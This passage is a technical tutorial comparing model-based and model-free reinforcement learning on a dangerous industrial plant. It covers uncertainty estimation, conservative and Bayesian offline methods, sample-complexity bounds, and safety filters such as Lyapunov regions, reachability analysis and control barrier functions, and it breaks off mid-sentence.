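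An ensemble is a set of models trained on the same records, usually neural networks with different random starting weights. Their predictions tend to agree where data is plentiful and differ where it is scarce, so the spread between them estimates the uncertainty due to limited data. Each network can also output a variance to estimate the noise, in which case the spread is measured between the networks' mean predictions.

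However, the networks can agree and still be wrong. If the log contains high power only in Normal, where it does no direct harm, every network may predict that it does no harm in Hot either. Qiao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Model-Based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* that uncertainty estimates from neural networks can be unreliable.

A Gaussian process bases its estimate on an explicit assumption about how similar the plant's responses are at nearby states. The engineer chooses a function k(x, x′) that gives the assumed covariance between the responses at x and x′. After one record at x₀, with measurement noise of variance σ², the remaining variance at x is

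k(x, x) − k(x, x₀)² / (k(x₀, x₀) + σ²)

Suppose k falls off as a bell curve with a width of 10 degrees and a height of 1, and σ is 0.1. The standard deviation is then about 0.1 at the recorded temperature, 0.8 ten degrees away and 1.0 thirty degrees away. With a width of 30 degrees, it would be 0.34 ten degrees away. So the estimate depends on the assumed width, and an assumption of smoothness fits badly if the plant trips suddenly at a certain temperature. Exact Gaussian processes also become slow with many records, because the computing time of the standard calculation grows with the cube of the number of records. But under stated assumptions, they give error bounds that can support a safety guarantee.

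### Penalising uncertain predictions

Conservative methods discourage the policy from relying on uncertain predictions. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from the reward of every imagined step:

penalised reward = r(s, a) − λ u(s, a)

Here u(s, a) is the estimated error of the model for that state and action, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Yu and colleagues prove that if u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, a policy's penalised value in the model is no higher than its real value on the plant. Optimising the penalised value therefore raises a lower limit on real performance. The resulting policy's real value is also at least that of any other policy minus twice the total penalty the other policy would incur in the model.

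The λ in the proof can be very large. If the engineer knows only that no reward exceeds 100 in size, then λ is 0.9 × 100 / 0.1 = 900 at a discount factor of 0.9. An estimated error of 0.01 would then lower the reward by 9 per step, more than four times the reward for high power.

In practice, Yu and colleagues let the user choose λ and set u to the largest standard deviation that any network in an ensemble predicts. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) classifies it as an estimate of noise, but the argument for the penalty is about the model's error.

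MOPO learned a model from recordings of a simulated two-legged robot running, and used it to train the robot to jump while running. It scored 4,017 on this task, against 1,809 for the best recorded run and 1,070 for the best model-free method. It did worse when the data came from a single half-trained policy. In one such walking task, it scored 17.8, against 81.3 for a model-free method.

Reward can outweigh this penalty, just as it can outweigh the −100 for a trip. Suppose a model of the example plant is learned from data with only one step at high power in Hot, and that step happened not to cause a trip. The model therefore predicts no trips. If the penalty for that action is 0.4 per step, the best policy in the model turns the power down in Hot, but if the penalty is 0.3, the best policy runs the plant hot until it trips.

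MOReL, which appeared at about the same time as MOPO, sets a hard threshold on uncertainty. In its model, any action that exceeds the threshold ends the episode with a large penalty. Yu and colleagues see an advantage in MOPO's softer rule because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. On a reactor, those risky actions would be a reason to prefer MOReL's threshold.

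COMBO applies the idea behind conservative Q-learning to imagined transitions. Without estimating uncertainty, it lowers the Q-values of states and actions that come from the model and not from the log. RAMBO instead trains the model to predict bad outcomes where it has little data. Qiao and colleagues found this pessimism hard to control. At RAMBO's published strength of 0.0003, it had little visible effect on the Q-values in their main example, while at 0.05 the Q-values fell without limit.

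Caution can also keep a model from improving once the policy runs on the plant. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Conservatism* that a cautious policy collects data mainly where the model is already good. A disturbance may then push the plant into a state that the model predicts badly. For robots that learn by imitation, they add a second policy that explores uncertain states from which the main policy should be able to recover. Since the same model predicts whether the main policy can recover, that prediction is also least reliable where data are scarce.

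### Averaging over plausible models

In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) question whether pessimism is always the right response to model error. Their Bayesian approach treats the true plant as one of many plausible models and looks for the policy with the highest average reward across them.

They illustrate this with a choice between two slot machines. In the records, the first pays out half the time and the second has never been played. A sufficiently pessimistic policy always plays the first. The Bayesian policy briefly tries the second, then stays with whichever seems better. It loses a little if the second machine is worse, but gains on every later play if it is better.

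The NEUBAY method trains an ensemble of 100 models and uses a single one throughout each imagined run. The policy has a memory of the run so far, so it can learn to change its behaviour as evidence about the plant comes in.

NEUBAY has no uncertainty penalty to hold down inflated Q-values, so it relies on long simulated runs, which give those values less weight. It still uses uncertainty to decide how long to trust the model, ending a run when the models disagree more than they do anywhere in the recorded data. Runs typically last 64 to 512 steps. When Ni and colleagues stopped runs earlier, at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the recorded data, the average score on the 12 main walking and running datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

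Ni and colleagues tested NEUBAY on 33 datasets of simulated robot tasks. It got the best score so far on seven, and three of these gains were statistically significant. Its average scores were lower than those of the strongest conservative methods.

| Tasks | Datasets | NEUBAY | Strongest comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, D4RL benchmark | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| Walking and running, NeoRL benchmark | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
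| Handling objects | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| Ant robot in a maze | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

For the last two rows, the comparison is with the best model-based method.

NEUBAY's performance depended heavily on the kind of data. It was among the best methods on 5 of the 11 datasets from poor policies and on 5 of the 7 datasets with medium-quality data and moderate variety, but on only 3 of the 15 with medium-quality data and little variety. The logs of a well-run plant also have little variety, so they resemble the group on which NEUBAY did worst.

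Adding a penalty to NEUBAY helped on some datasets and hurt on others. In one hopping task, it raised the score from 54.2 to 105.8. A small penalty left the average score across the 12 main datasets almost unchanged, while the largest penalty lowered it to 57.4.

*Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (Lin, Wang and Zheng, 2026) takes a middle position between using the average and using the worst case. It averages over several models but gives more weight to those that predict worse outcomes. If three models value an action at 20, 10 and 0, the plain average is 10 and the worst case is 0. With weights proportional to exp(−value/10), the weighted average is about 4.2.

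### Predicting ten steps at once

Long imagined runs are also possible if the model makes fewer predictions. In *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks*, Park, Park and colleagues (2025) train a model that takes a chunk of ten actions and predicts the state after the last one. A run of 100 steps then needs ten predictions instead of 100. On a button puzzle, the errors of a one-step model kept growing over 100 steps, while those of models with longer chunks stayed much smaller.

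Their method, MAC, generates candidate chunks that resemble recorded behaviour and picks the one with the highest learned value. This keeps the policy close to the data without an uncertainty penalty. They tested it on three of the long robot tasks on which standard offline methods had failed, with 100 million transitions for each.

| Method | Eight cubes | 20 buttons | Large maze |
|---|---|---|---|
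| SHARSA (model-free) | 19% | 91% | 43% |
| SAC+BC with multi-step targets (model-free) | 0% | 19% | 82% |
| Best earlier model-based method | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| MAC | 30% | 99% | 0% |

One of the earlier methods also predicts whole chunks but uses them to plan at decision time. It scored 0% on all three tasks, so predicting chunks was not enough by itself.

MAC failed in the maze, where a humanoid robot has to walk. Park and colleagues attribute the failure to the abrupt changes in motion when the robot's feet strike the ground, which are hard to model. Chunks that were too long also reduced performance.

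Random faults cause two further problems. MAC's model predicts a single next state, so it can't represent a 20% chance of a trip, although Park and colleagues suggest that a model with random outcomes could replace it. And a controller that carries out a whole chunk of actions without checking the plant's state can't respond to changes along the way. On the example plant, the optimal policy turns the power down as soon as the plant gets hot, and its value from Normal is 16.90. The best sequence fixed in advance that never risks a trip alternates between high and low power, and its value from Normal is 15.26.

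### When one failure is unacceptable

After deployment, a Bayesian policy may try actions that are not in the recorded data, because it can learn from the results. This is reasonable for a slot machine, where a bad try wastes one play, but on a reactor the first try may cause an accident.

The policy with the best average value across an ensemble can still be risky. Suppose the example plant has an ensemble of 100 models, of which four have the correct trip probability of 0.2 for high power in Hot and the other 96 predict no trips. Running hot until something goes wrong is worth about −65.7 in the four models and 20 in the rest, an average of about 16.6. Turning the power down is worth 16.21 in all of them. The policy with the best average runs the plant hot, even though four models predict that this will almost certainly end in a trip. If five models had the correct probability, the policy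 with the best average would turn the power down.

A policy that optimises for the worst model would avoid high power in Hot if even one of the 100 models predicted trips. This is closer to what a safety engineer wants, but it rules out many harmless actions. Ni and colleagues recommend their method for settings where the policy can adapt after deployment, and say uncertainty penalties can be added back where safety comes first.

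They also chose two of NEUBAY's settings separately for each dataset by running the trained policies in the true environment. They call this common practice for such benchmarks, but it is not an option on a dangerous plant.

Conservative methods can also fail, because they depend on recognising which predictions are uncertain. Yu and colleagues caution that without reliable uncertainty estimates, a policy may behave unpredictably in an unfamiliar situation. If all 100 models wrongly predict that high power in Hot is harmless, both the average and the worst case favour high power, and a penalty based on differences between their predictions is close to zero. Correcting the models requires information from outside the log, such as the plant's physics or an operating limit set by its engineers.

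## How much plant data does a model save?

Engineers accept the risk of a wrong model mainly because a model should reduce the number of steps they take on the plant. The saving depends on which algorithms they compare and on what the model assumes. In theory it ranges from nothing to a factor of many thousands, and in a recent test on real robots it was 23%. These figures don't measure accidents, and a method that halves the number of steps may still cause just as many trips.

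### Tables with free sampling

The simplest comparison assumes that the learner can sample any action in any state any number of times. Theorists call this "access to a generative model". A simulator provides it, but a plant usually doesn't, because someone has to bring the plant into the state first. This access removes the problem of exploration, so the methods differ only in how they use their data.

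The results depend on these quantities:

- S is the number of states and A the number of actions.
- γ is the discount factor. The fraction 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps over which rewards still matter, which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.
- ε is the largest acceptable error in a value, if every reward lies between 0 and 1.

The model-based method counts outcomes to estimate the transition probabilities, then solves the estimated model as if it were exact. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (Agarwal, Kakade and Yang, 2020) proves that the method finds a policy within ε of the best with on the order of SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) samples. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, no method can guarantee the same accuracy on every plant with fewer samples.

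Li, Cai and colleagues (2021) proved in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?* that plain Q-learning needs at most SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples to bring every entry of the table within ε of its correct value. They also constructed a plant with four states and two actions on which the samples Q-learning needs do grow with the fourth power of 1/(1 − γ). The third-power result for counting applies to a policy rather than a table, but counting also achieves the third power for the table.

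| Method | Order of samples | With S = 1,000, A = 10, γ = 0.99, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Count, then solve the model | SA/((1 − γ)³ε²) | 10 billion |
| Plain Q-learning | SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) | 1 trillion |

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the ratio is 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 in this example and 10 when γ is 0.9. The totals are huge because the bounds cover the hardest plant of each size. Most plants need far less data.

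The counted model can be very inaccurate and still lead to a good policy. With ten million states, each action could lead to any of ten million next states, but the bound requires only about a million samples of each action in each state, so most entries in the model are zero. Planning still works because it uses only the average value of the next state, which a million samples can estimate well.

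Q-learning needs extra data because the maximum in its target causes maximisation bias. Li and colleagues show that it doesn't need this extra data when there is only one action, since there is then no maximum to take. They also note that nobody had proved that double Q-learning, the usual correction for this bias, needs less data than plain Q-learning.

The learning rate matters even more. A rate of 1/n on the nth visit satisfies the convergence theorem, but the guarantee that Li and colleagues list for it contains the factor 2 to the power 1/(1 − γ), about 10³⁰ when γ is 0.99. This rate makes each entry a plain average of all its targets, including early ones computed from an inaccurate table. The better bound is for a rate close to 1/(1 + (1 − γ)n). With the same γ, that rate is still 0.5 after 100 visits, so the early targets lose their influence sooner.

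### A model-free method without the gap

The factor of 100 applies to plain Q-learning, not to model-free methods in general. *Variance-reduced Q-learning is minimax optimal* (2019) proves that a modified version reaches the third power, up to a logarithmic factor. Agarwal and colleagues say a model-free method from 2018 was the first to reach the best rate for policies without requiring a very large sample.

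Variance reduction works by freezing a copy of the table from time to time. The learner uses a large batch of samples to estimate the average target under the frozen copy. After that, each new sample only has to correct for the difference between the current table and the copy:

new target = target from the current table − target from the frozen copy + batch average

Both targets use the same observed next state, so most of the randomness cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Suppose the frozen copy values Hot at 16.0 and the current table values it at 16.2. For high power in Hot, the difference between the two targets is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 if the plant stays hot and 0 if it trips. The ordinary targets for those two outcomes, 16.59 and −100, differ by more than 116. The batch average still depends on how often the plant trips, so someone must first collect data that includes trips.

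*Variance-Reduced Cascade Q-learning* (Boveiri and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2024) reaches the best rate with another model-free algorithm. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) also gives both powers and says that variance reduction can close the gap.

### When the learner has to get there itself

On a plant, the learner can sample a state only by reaching it. In this setting, theorists often measure regret, the total reward the learner loses while learning compared with the best policy. For K episodes of H steps each, with S states and A actions, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give a model-based method whose regret grows as the square root of SAH³K, which is the best possible apart from logarithms. Their bound for a version of Q-learning grows as the square root of SAH⁵K.

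To guarantee the same average loss per episode, the Q-learning version therefore needs H² times as many episodes, or 10,000 times for 100-step episodes. This ratio compares two guarantees, and the algorithm may do better than its guarantee.

Low regret is a poor measure of safety because a trip adds to regret only as lost reward. The methods that achieve low regret also add a bonus for rarely tried actions, which carries the same risk as Sutton's bonus in Dyna-Q.

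### Memory

With S states and A actions, a Q-table has SA entries and a full table of transition probabilities has S²A. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is 10,000 entries compared with 10 million. Chen and colleagues define a model-free algorithm as one that uses much less memory than the full model would, however many samples it collects. By that definition, a Q-learner that keeps every transition for replay may stop being model-free. Chen and colleagues call it an open question whether a model-free method can match the best data efficiency in every case and keep its memory advantage.

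A modern computer can easily store 10 million numbers, and an engineer can leave out the zeros. On a linear plant, a Q-function has little or no storage advantage over a model. With 10 states and 3 inputs, the model's matrices A and B contain 130 numbers, while the matrix of a quadratic Q-function contains 169, or 91 if the computer stores each symmetric pair once.

### Linear plants

Tu and Recht compared the two families on linear plants with n state variables, d inputs (d ≤ n) and Gaussian disturbances. Their results describe what happens as the amount of data becomes very large.

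The first task was to evaluate a fixed controller that already stabilises the plant. Its future cost is a quadratic function of the state, xᵀPx, so evaluating the controller means estimating the matrix P. The model-based method uses least squares to estimate how the controlled plant moves from one state to the next, then calculates P from that estimate. The model-free method, least-squares temporal difference learning, estimates P directly from the observed costs.

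Tu and Recht proved that the model-free method always has the larger error in the long run. They measured the gap on a family of plants in which the controlled state shrinks by one factor in some directions and by another in the rest. For a plant with n state variables, the squared error after T steps is at most of order n²/T with a model and at least of order n³/T without one. With ten state variables, the model-free method therefore needs about ten times as much data to reach the same error. The comparison slightly favours the model-free method, because Tu and Recht supply it with the true average cost, which it would normally have to estimate.

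This evaluation does not require separate estimates of A and B, so the reactor's log under u = −1.2x would be enough to evaluate the old controller, though not to design a new one.

The model-free method loses information when it reduces each step to a single equation about costs. With ten state variables, P has 55 unknown numbers, so the method needs at least 55 steps even without disturbances. The model has 100 unknown numbers, but each step gives ten equations, one for the change in each variable, so ten steps can be enough.

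Tu and Recht then compared methods for finding a controller. They chose stable plants whose inputs can completely cancel the predictable part of the next state, and put no penalty on the input. The model-based method applies random inputs and uses certainty equivalence. The model-free method, a policy gradient method, adds random noise to the inputs the controller chooses, then adjusts the controller's gains towards inputs that led to lower costs.

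A policy gradient method has to determine which of many random inputs caused a change in the total cost. Subtracting a baseline, which is an estimate of the expected cost, can make this easier. The table shows how the learned controller's extra cost grows in a simple family of plants, with N experiments of T steps each. The policy gradient entries are lower bounds.

| Method | Extra cost, order of | Data relative to the model, with n = 10, d = 3, T = 20 |
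|---|---|---|
| Model and certainty equivalence | nd/N | 1 |
| Policy gradient, simple baseline | T²dn³/N | 40,000 |
| Policy gradient, exact value function as baseline | Tdn²/N | 200 |
| Policy gradient, exact advantage function as baseline | d²n/N | 3 |

The gap falls to a single factor of d when the learner uses the advantage function, which is an action's Q-value minus the value of the state. But Tu and Recht give the learner the exact function, and computing it requires the plant's dynamics. A model-free learner doesn't know the dynamics, so in practice it would have to estimate the function from the same data.

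For a plant with one state variable and one input, such as the reactor, n and d are both 1, so these results predict no saving from dimension. The reactor is also unstable, and the results don't cover finding a controller for an unstable plant.

### Experiments that count real interactions

The best-known early demonstration is PILCO, which Deisenroth and Rasmussen published in 2011. It fits a Gaussian process to the recorded transitions and accounts for the model's uncertainty when improving the controller. With 17.5 seconds of data from a real cart with a hanging pole, it learned to swing the pole up and balance it. The result was striking, but the plant has only four state variables and moves smoothly, which suits a Gaussian process well.

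More recently, Zheng, Sukhija and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Soft Robotic Dynamics with Active Exploration*, tested two methods on a soft robotic arm with six air chambers. The first trained an ensemble of neural networks to predict the arm's motion and used it for planning. The second was soft actor-critic (SAC), a model-free method that learned directly on the arm.

The result depended on whether the target changed. With a fixed target, SAC did about as well after 4,000 transitions as a model-based method trained for that target, although Zheng and colleagues ran SAC only once. When the target changed from episode to episode, SAC made no progress in 40,000 transitions (12 hours), twice the data the model-based methods received. With the best model, the tip of the arm came to within 2 millimetres of 20 random targets on average. The arm's response to an action doesn't depend on the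 target, so one model works for every target, whereas SAC had to learn how the value of each action changes with the target.

How the model's data were collected also mattered. Zheng and colleagues' method steers the arm towards states where the model's predictions are most uncertain. In simulation, this led to a prediction error 4.6 times smaller than with random actions. Even with five times as much data, random exploration still performed much worse on a distant target, because independent random actions tend to cancel out and leave the arm near its resting position.

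Model-free methods can also learn quickly on hardware. *Reinforcement Learning from Real-Robot Interaction without High-Quality State Estimates* (2026) cites work by Smith and colleagues in which a four-legged robot learned to walk forward in 20 minutes. The model-based method DayDreamer took about an hour on a similar robot, but its task was harder because the robot started on its back and had to get up first. Fast model-free methods reuse logged data through experience replay, which gives them some of the information that a model would extract from the same log.

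Adding a model to such a learner may therefore save only a little. *WorldSample* (2026) tested this on real robots that learned with demonstrations and human interventions. Transitions generated by a learned model reduced the average training time from 83 minutes to 64, a 23% saving in physical interaction. The model had learned from general video, but it predicted poorly until it was adapted with data from the robot.

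Larger savings are sometimes measured in simulated steps. In *First Order Model-Based RL through Decoupled Backpropagation* (2025), a model-based method needed fewer than 4 million simulator steps, less than a tenth of what the model-free method PPO needed. The finished policies ran on a real robot, but the smaller number of steps saved computation and did not reduce wear on the robot.

### From samples to accidents

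On a dangerous plant, some of the samples in these comparisons would be accidents. Suppose the true chance of a trip at high power in Hot is 20%, and an engineer wants to estimate it with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The standard error after m trials is √(0.2 × 0.8 / m), so the engineer needs 64 trials, about 13 of which would end in a trip.

A Q-table needs the same number of trials, because with a learning rate of 1/n its entry contains the same information as the count. If the rest of the table is correct, the entry's standard error after 64 trials is about 5.8.

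A constant learning rate does worse. It has to be about 0.03 to give the same standard error, and at that rate the starting value keeps more than 1% of its original weight until about the 147th trial. By then the plant has tripped about 29 times.

The table shows how many trials and accidents it takes to estimate a trip probability with a standard error of a quarter of its true value. A rarer hazard takes more trials but almost the same number of accidents.

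| True chance of a trip | Trials | Expected trips |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64 | 13 |
| 1% | 1,584 | 16 |
| 0.1% | 15,984 | 16 |

A learner can choose the right action after fewer accidents than it needs to measure the risk. On the example plant, high power in Hot is worth using only if it causes a trip less than about 0.33% of the time. One trip in the first few trials is strong evidence that the chance is higher, and either kind of learner could then stop using high power. Showing that the action is safe enough takes longer, because it takes about 920 trials without a trip to put the chance below 0.33% with 95% confidence.

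If the owner later raises the penalty for a trip, an engineer with a model built from transition counts can recompute the policy without any new trips. A Q-learner has to trip the plant again to learn the new penalty, unless it kept its transitions and can replay them with the new reward.

### Knowledge from safe states

A model can prevent the first accidents only if its structure lets it use data from safe states to predict what happens in dangerous ones. The linear model of the reactor does this. Beyond a deviation of 5 degrees, the heater is too weak to bring the reactor back. This limit equals b/(a − 1), and an engineer can estimate a and b from deviations of less than 1 degree, without losing control of the reactor. However, if the estimate of a is off by up to 0.02 in either direction, the predicted limit can be anywhere from about 4.2 to 6.3 degrees. The prediction also fails if the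 reactor stops behaving linearly before it gets that hot.

A Q-table with a separate entry for each degree could learn this limit only by crossing it. A quadratic Q-function would extrapolate incorrectly. With the costs used earlier, a small deviation x gives a future cost of about 3.12x², apart from the constant due to disturbances. At 6 degrees this formula gives about 112, but the true cost grows without bound because the heater is too weak. The learned costs don't reflect the heater's limit because the heater never reached it in the data. With a model, the engineer can add the heater's limit afterwards.

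Some structural assumptions reduce the data needed but do not prevent accidents. Cui and Yang (2020), in *Is Plug-in Solver Sample-Efficient for Feature-based Reinforcement Learning?*, assume that the next-state probabilities for every state-action pair are a weighted average of those for a few known "anchor" pairs. The data needed then scales with the number of anchors, so having 20 anchors instead of 10,000 pairs reduces it by a factor of 500. They note that a model-free method reaches the same rate, so the saving comes from the assumption and is available to both model-based and model-free methods.

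At least one anchor must be able to cause a trip, though, because a weighted average of anchors that never cause one gives a zero chance of a trip. For the model to assign a 20% chance of a trip to high power in Hot, at least one anchor must have a chance of 20% or more, and someone has to sample that anchor.

A flexible model can also make wrong predictions in a dangerous state. In one simulation, Zheng and colleagues trained a model of a soft arm in empty space and then placed a solid ball in the arm's path. The model predicted that the arm would pass through the ball. A second model, trained with the ball in place, predicted the contact correctly, but its training data included collisions.

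## How can a model keep the plant within limits while learning continues?

An engineer can use a model to check the actions a learner chooses, rather than to choose them. A safety filter between the learner and the plant passes an action on if the model predicts that the plant will stay in the safe set, and changes the action if not. The model has to do less here than in planning, because it doesn't need to predict rewards and its predictions start from states that are already safe. But the engineer has to know how wrong the predictions could be.

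### The parts of a safety filter

Most designs have the same four parts:

- an initial safe set, often a small region around the operating point
- a backup controller that can keep the plant in that set
- a model of the plant with a bound on its error
- a test for every proposed action

An action passes the test if every outcome within the error bound leaves the plant in a state that the backup controller can still handle. So after each step, at least one safe action remains: the one the backup controller would take. This argument holds for any learner, even one that acts at random.

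For the example plant, the safe set contains Normal and Hot, the backup controller uses low power, and the test blocks high power in Hot. The filter doesn't need the trip probability of 0.2 to prevent every trip, but the model must include a trip as a possible outcome of high power in Hot. If the model omits that outcome, the filter allows the action.

### Lyapunov functions and a growing safe set

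A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state. The number is zero at the operating point and positive everywhere else, like the energy of a pendulum relative to its resting position. Suppose a controller makes the number fall at every step from every state where it is positive but below a certain level. A plant that starts below that level then stays below it and eventually settles at the operating point. The states below that level form a region of attraction, which can serve as the safe set.

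Better knowledge of the plant makes the provable region larger. In the reactor example without disturbances, suppose the controller is u = −x, the heater can change by at most 1 in either direction, and the Lyapunov function is the squared deviation. If a could be as high as 1.2 and b as low as 0.4, a deviation x above 1 degree moves at worst to 1.2x − 0.4, which is smaller than x only if x is below 2 degrees. Narrower ranges around the true values of a and b would raise that limit.

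| Largest possible error in a and in b | Region the engineer can certify |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | up to 2 degrees |
| 0.02 | up to 4 degrees |
| 0.01 | up to about 4.5 degrees |
| 0 | up to 5 degrees |

While the certified limit is 2 degrees, the learner can try any heater setting that cannot take the reactor past that limit. For instance, when the reactor is 1.5 degrees too hot, the learner can still raise the heater setting by 0.33.

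Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, turned this idea into a learning algorithm:

1. Fit a Gaussian process to the measurements so far.
2. Improve the controller, then find the largest region in which the worst-case prediction of the Lyapunov function falls at every point of a grid, with an allowance for the gaps between points.
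3. Among the actions that cannot take the plant out of this region, try the one with the most uncertain outcome.
4. Add the measurement and repeat.

Because a Gaussian process becomes more certain mainly near its data, the region grows outwards a little at a time.

The proof assumes that the plant has no random disturbances, that its response changes smoothly, and that the engineer can bound how complicated the unknown part of the response is. It also requires a Lyapunov function and a starting controller that works in a small region. Under these conditions, with a probability the engineer chooses, the certified region always lies within the true one and no experiment leaves it. After finitely many measurements, the algorithm can also certify at least as large a region as a learner that knew the plant's response to within a small error.

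Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version on a simulated upright pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The initial model underestimated the pendulum's mass and left out friction. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown considerably, and the pendulum never fell. However, they replaced the proven error bound, which was too cautious to learn quickly, with a bound of two standard deviations. This bound holds with high probability for each state separately, but not for all states at once, so the full guarantee did not apply to the simulation.

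### Reachability analysis

A region of attraction can be smaller than the safe set, because the plant has to settle at its operating point as well as stay within limits. Reachability analysis computes the largest safe set directly. It starts with the forbidden states and adds every state from which no input can reliably keep the plant out of them. It then treats the added states as forbidden and repeats until there are no more states to add.

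Suppose the reactor must stay within 8 degrees of its target and disturbances can reach 0.1 degrees per step. Even with the heater turned down fully, a deviation x can move to 1.1x − 0.5 + 0.1. This exceeds 8 when x is above 7.64, so the controller must avoid those states. It must also avoid states above 7.31, because they can lead to states above 7.64. Repeating this calculation lowers the boundary until it settles at 4. A reactor 6 degrees above its target is still within its limit, but the worst disturbances would carry it past 8 whatever the controller did.

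The method assumes a model and a bound on disturbances, and an engineer can treat the model's error as part of the disturbance. It guarantees that a plant inside the set can stay there for every disturbance within the bound. The filter needs to intervene only when an action could take the plant out of the set. As new data tighten the error bound, the engineer can repeat the calculation to get a larger set.

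The drawback is that, for continuous states, a computer does this on a grid that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, a plant with two state variables needs 10,000 points and one with six needs a trillion. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at six variables.

### Control barrier functions

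A control barrier function avoids the grid if the engineer can write down a suitable formula for the safe set. The function h(x) is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. The filter allows an action only if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(current state)

where η is a number between 0 and 1. The margin h may shrink by at most the share η per step, so it never becomes negative. If the requested input breaks this rule, the filter applies the closest input that satisfies it.

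Suppose a plant's next state is x + 0.1u + d, where the disturbance d is at most 0.01 in either direction. The limit is x ≤ 1, so the margin is h(x) = 1 − x, and the margin may shrink by at most 20% per step. At x = 0.9 the margin is 0.1, so the next margin must be at least 0.08 and the next state at most 0.92. With the worst disturbance, this requires 0.9 + 0.1u + 0.01 ≤ 0.92, or u ≤ 0.1. If the learner requests u = 1, the filter reduces it to 0.1.

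The filter allows u up to 2(1 − x) − 0.1. A request for 1 passes unchanged up to x = 0.45. At x = 0.95 the filter allows no positive input, and at the limit, x = 1, it requires an input of −0.1 or lower to cancel the worst disturbance. A learner that always requests 1 will bring an undisturbed plant up to x = 0.95 but not beyond it.

Now suppose the true gain is 1.0 instead of 0.1. At x = 0.9 the filter still allows an input of 0.1, but the state can reach 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.01 = 1.01, which is over the limit. The overshoot can be larger when the state starts further from the limit, because the filter allows larger inputs there. At x = 0.5 it allows 0.9, and the state can jump to 1.41. The guarantee therefore holds only if the model's error stays within the assumed bound.

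An engineer who knows only that the gain is between 0.1 and 1.0 can design the filter for the whole range. At x = 0.9, the filter must cut the request to 0.01. If the engineer later learns from data that the gain is at most 0.2, the filter can allow 0.05. Learning the model makes the filter less restrictive, and the guarantee still holds if the new bound is correct.

The distance to the limit worked as a barrier here because the plant can stop in one step. For a car approaching a wall, a better barrier is the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. If the car is travelling at 10 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, this barrier reaches zero 10 metres from the wall. Schoellig and colleagues note that barriers are generally hard to find for nonlinear plants and usually cover only part of the true safe set. An engineer who has already done a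 reachability calculation can use its result as the barrier.

### Predictive safety filters and shields

A predictive safety filter doesn't need a formula for a large safe set. It needs only a small one, such as the car standing still, and plans a way back to it before allowing each action. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, describe the procedure:

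1. Search for a plan of, say, twenty steps that respects all limits and ends in the small safe set. Its first input should be as close as possible to the learner's request.
2. If there is such a plan, apply its first input.
3. If there is none, use the rest of the last successful plan, updated for the plant's current state.
4. If that plan has run out, the plant is in the small safe set, so use the local backup controller.

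The filter lets a car accelerate towards a wall if the car can still brake in time afterwards. The car usually does not carry out the planned braking, because the filter finds a new plan at the next step.

Because the model is imperfect, the plant will drift from the plan. The filter therefore keeps a reserve that grows with each planned step, so that replanning can correct the drift. It also keeps plans out of regions where the model is too uncertain. Wabersich and Zeilinger prove that if an initial plan exists and the model's error is small enough along the plans, the plant stays within its limits at all times with a chosen probability.

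In a test of the filter, a simulated pendulum had to swing from hanging down, at 0 degrees, to upright, at 180, without passing 185. The initial data covered only positions near the bottom. The small safe set was the region within 30 degrees of the bottom at low speed, where the pendulum is safe without any torque. The learner managed the swing-up after eight episodes, or 30 seconds, without a violation, and the filter intervened less as the model improved. The same learner broke the limits when it ran without the filter.

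Plans had to hold 2% of each limit in reserve after one step and 38% after twenty. Wabersich and Zeilinger chose these figures by simulation because the theorem establishes that a small enough model error exists but gives no convenient value for it.

If the model's error is larger than the designer assumed, the plant may reach a state from which no plan meets the limits. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) warn that even minor deviations from the model can cause this. They add a second planning problem with soft limits, which a plan may exceed for a penalty. This problem always has a solution, which steers the plant back to where the original filter works but can't undo a violation that has already happened.

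A shield works on a similar principle. It is a supervisor that overrides the policy before it does something unsafe, and researchers often compute it from a simplified model with finitely many states. For the example plant, a rule that forces low power in Hot would be a shield. According to Schoellig and colleagues, model predictive shielding simulates one fixed backup controller instead of searching for a plan. This is simpler, but it rejects actions that a different backup manoeuvre would have made safe.

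### Protecting a model-free learner

None of these tests depends on how the learner chose its action, so a filter that uses a model can protect a model-free learner. Schoellig and colleagues show this with their deep Q-network for balancing a pole on a simulated cart. They required the cart's position to stay between −1 and 2.4 and put a barrier-function filter between the network and the cart throughout training. The filtered learner stayed within these limits and reached high rewards with fewer interactions than the unfiltered learner, though the theory of filters does not guarantee faster learning.

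Oh and colleagues suggest that such gains arise because a filter removes experiments that would only have ended in failure. In one of their tasks, a simulated car earned reward for driving fast around a circle inside four walls, and a filter made learning much faster. In another, the car drove to a goal, often along a route with no obstacles in the way, and the filter sped up learning less.

The learner in these cases is still model-free, but the filter's designer must know enough about the cart to predict whether it can stop before the end of its track.

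### Does filtering cost performance?

A common objection is that a filter stops the learner from finding the best policy. Oh and colleagues prove that this need not happen, under these conditions:

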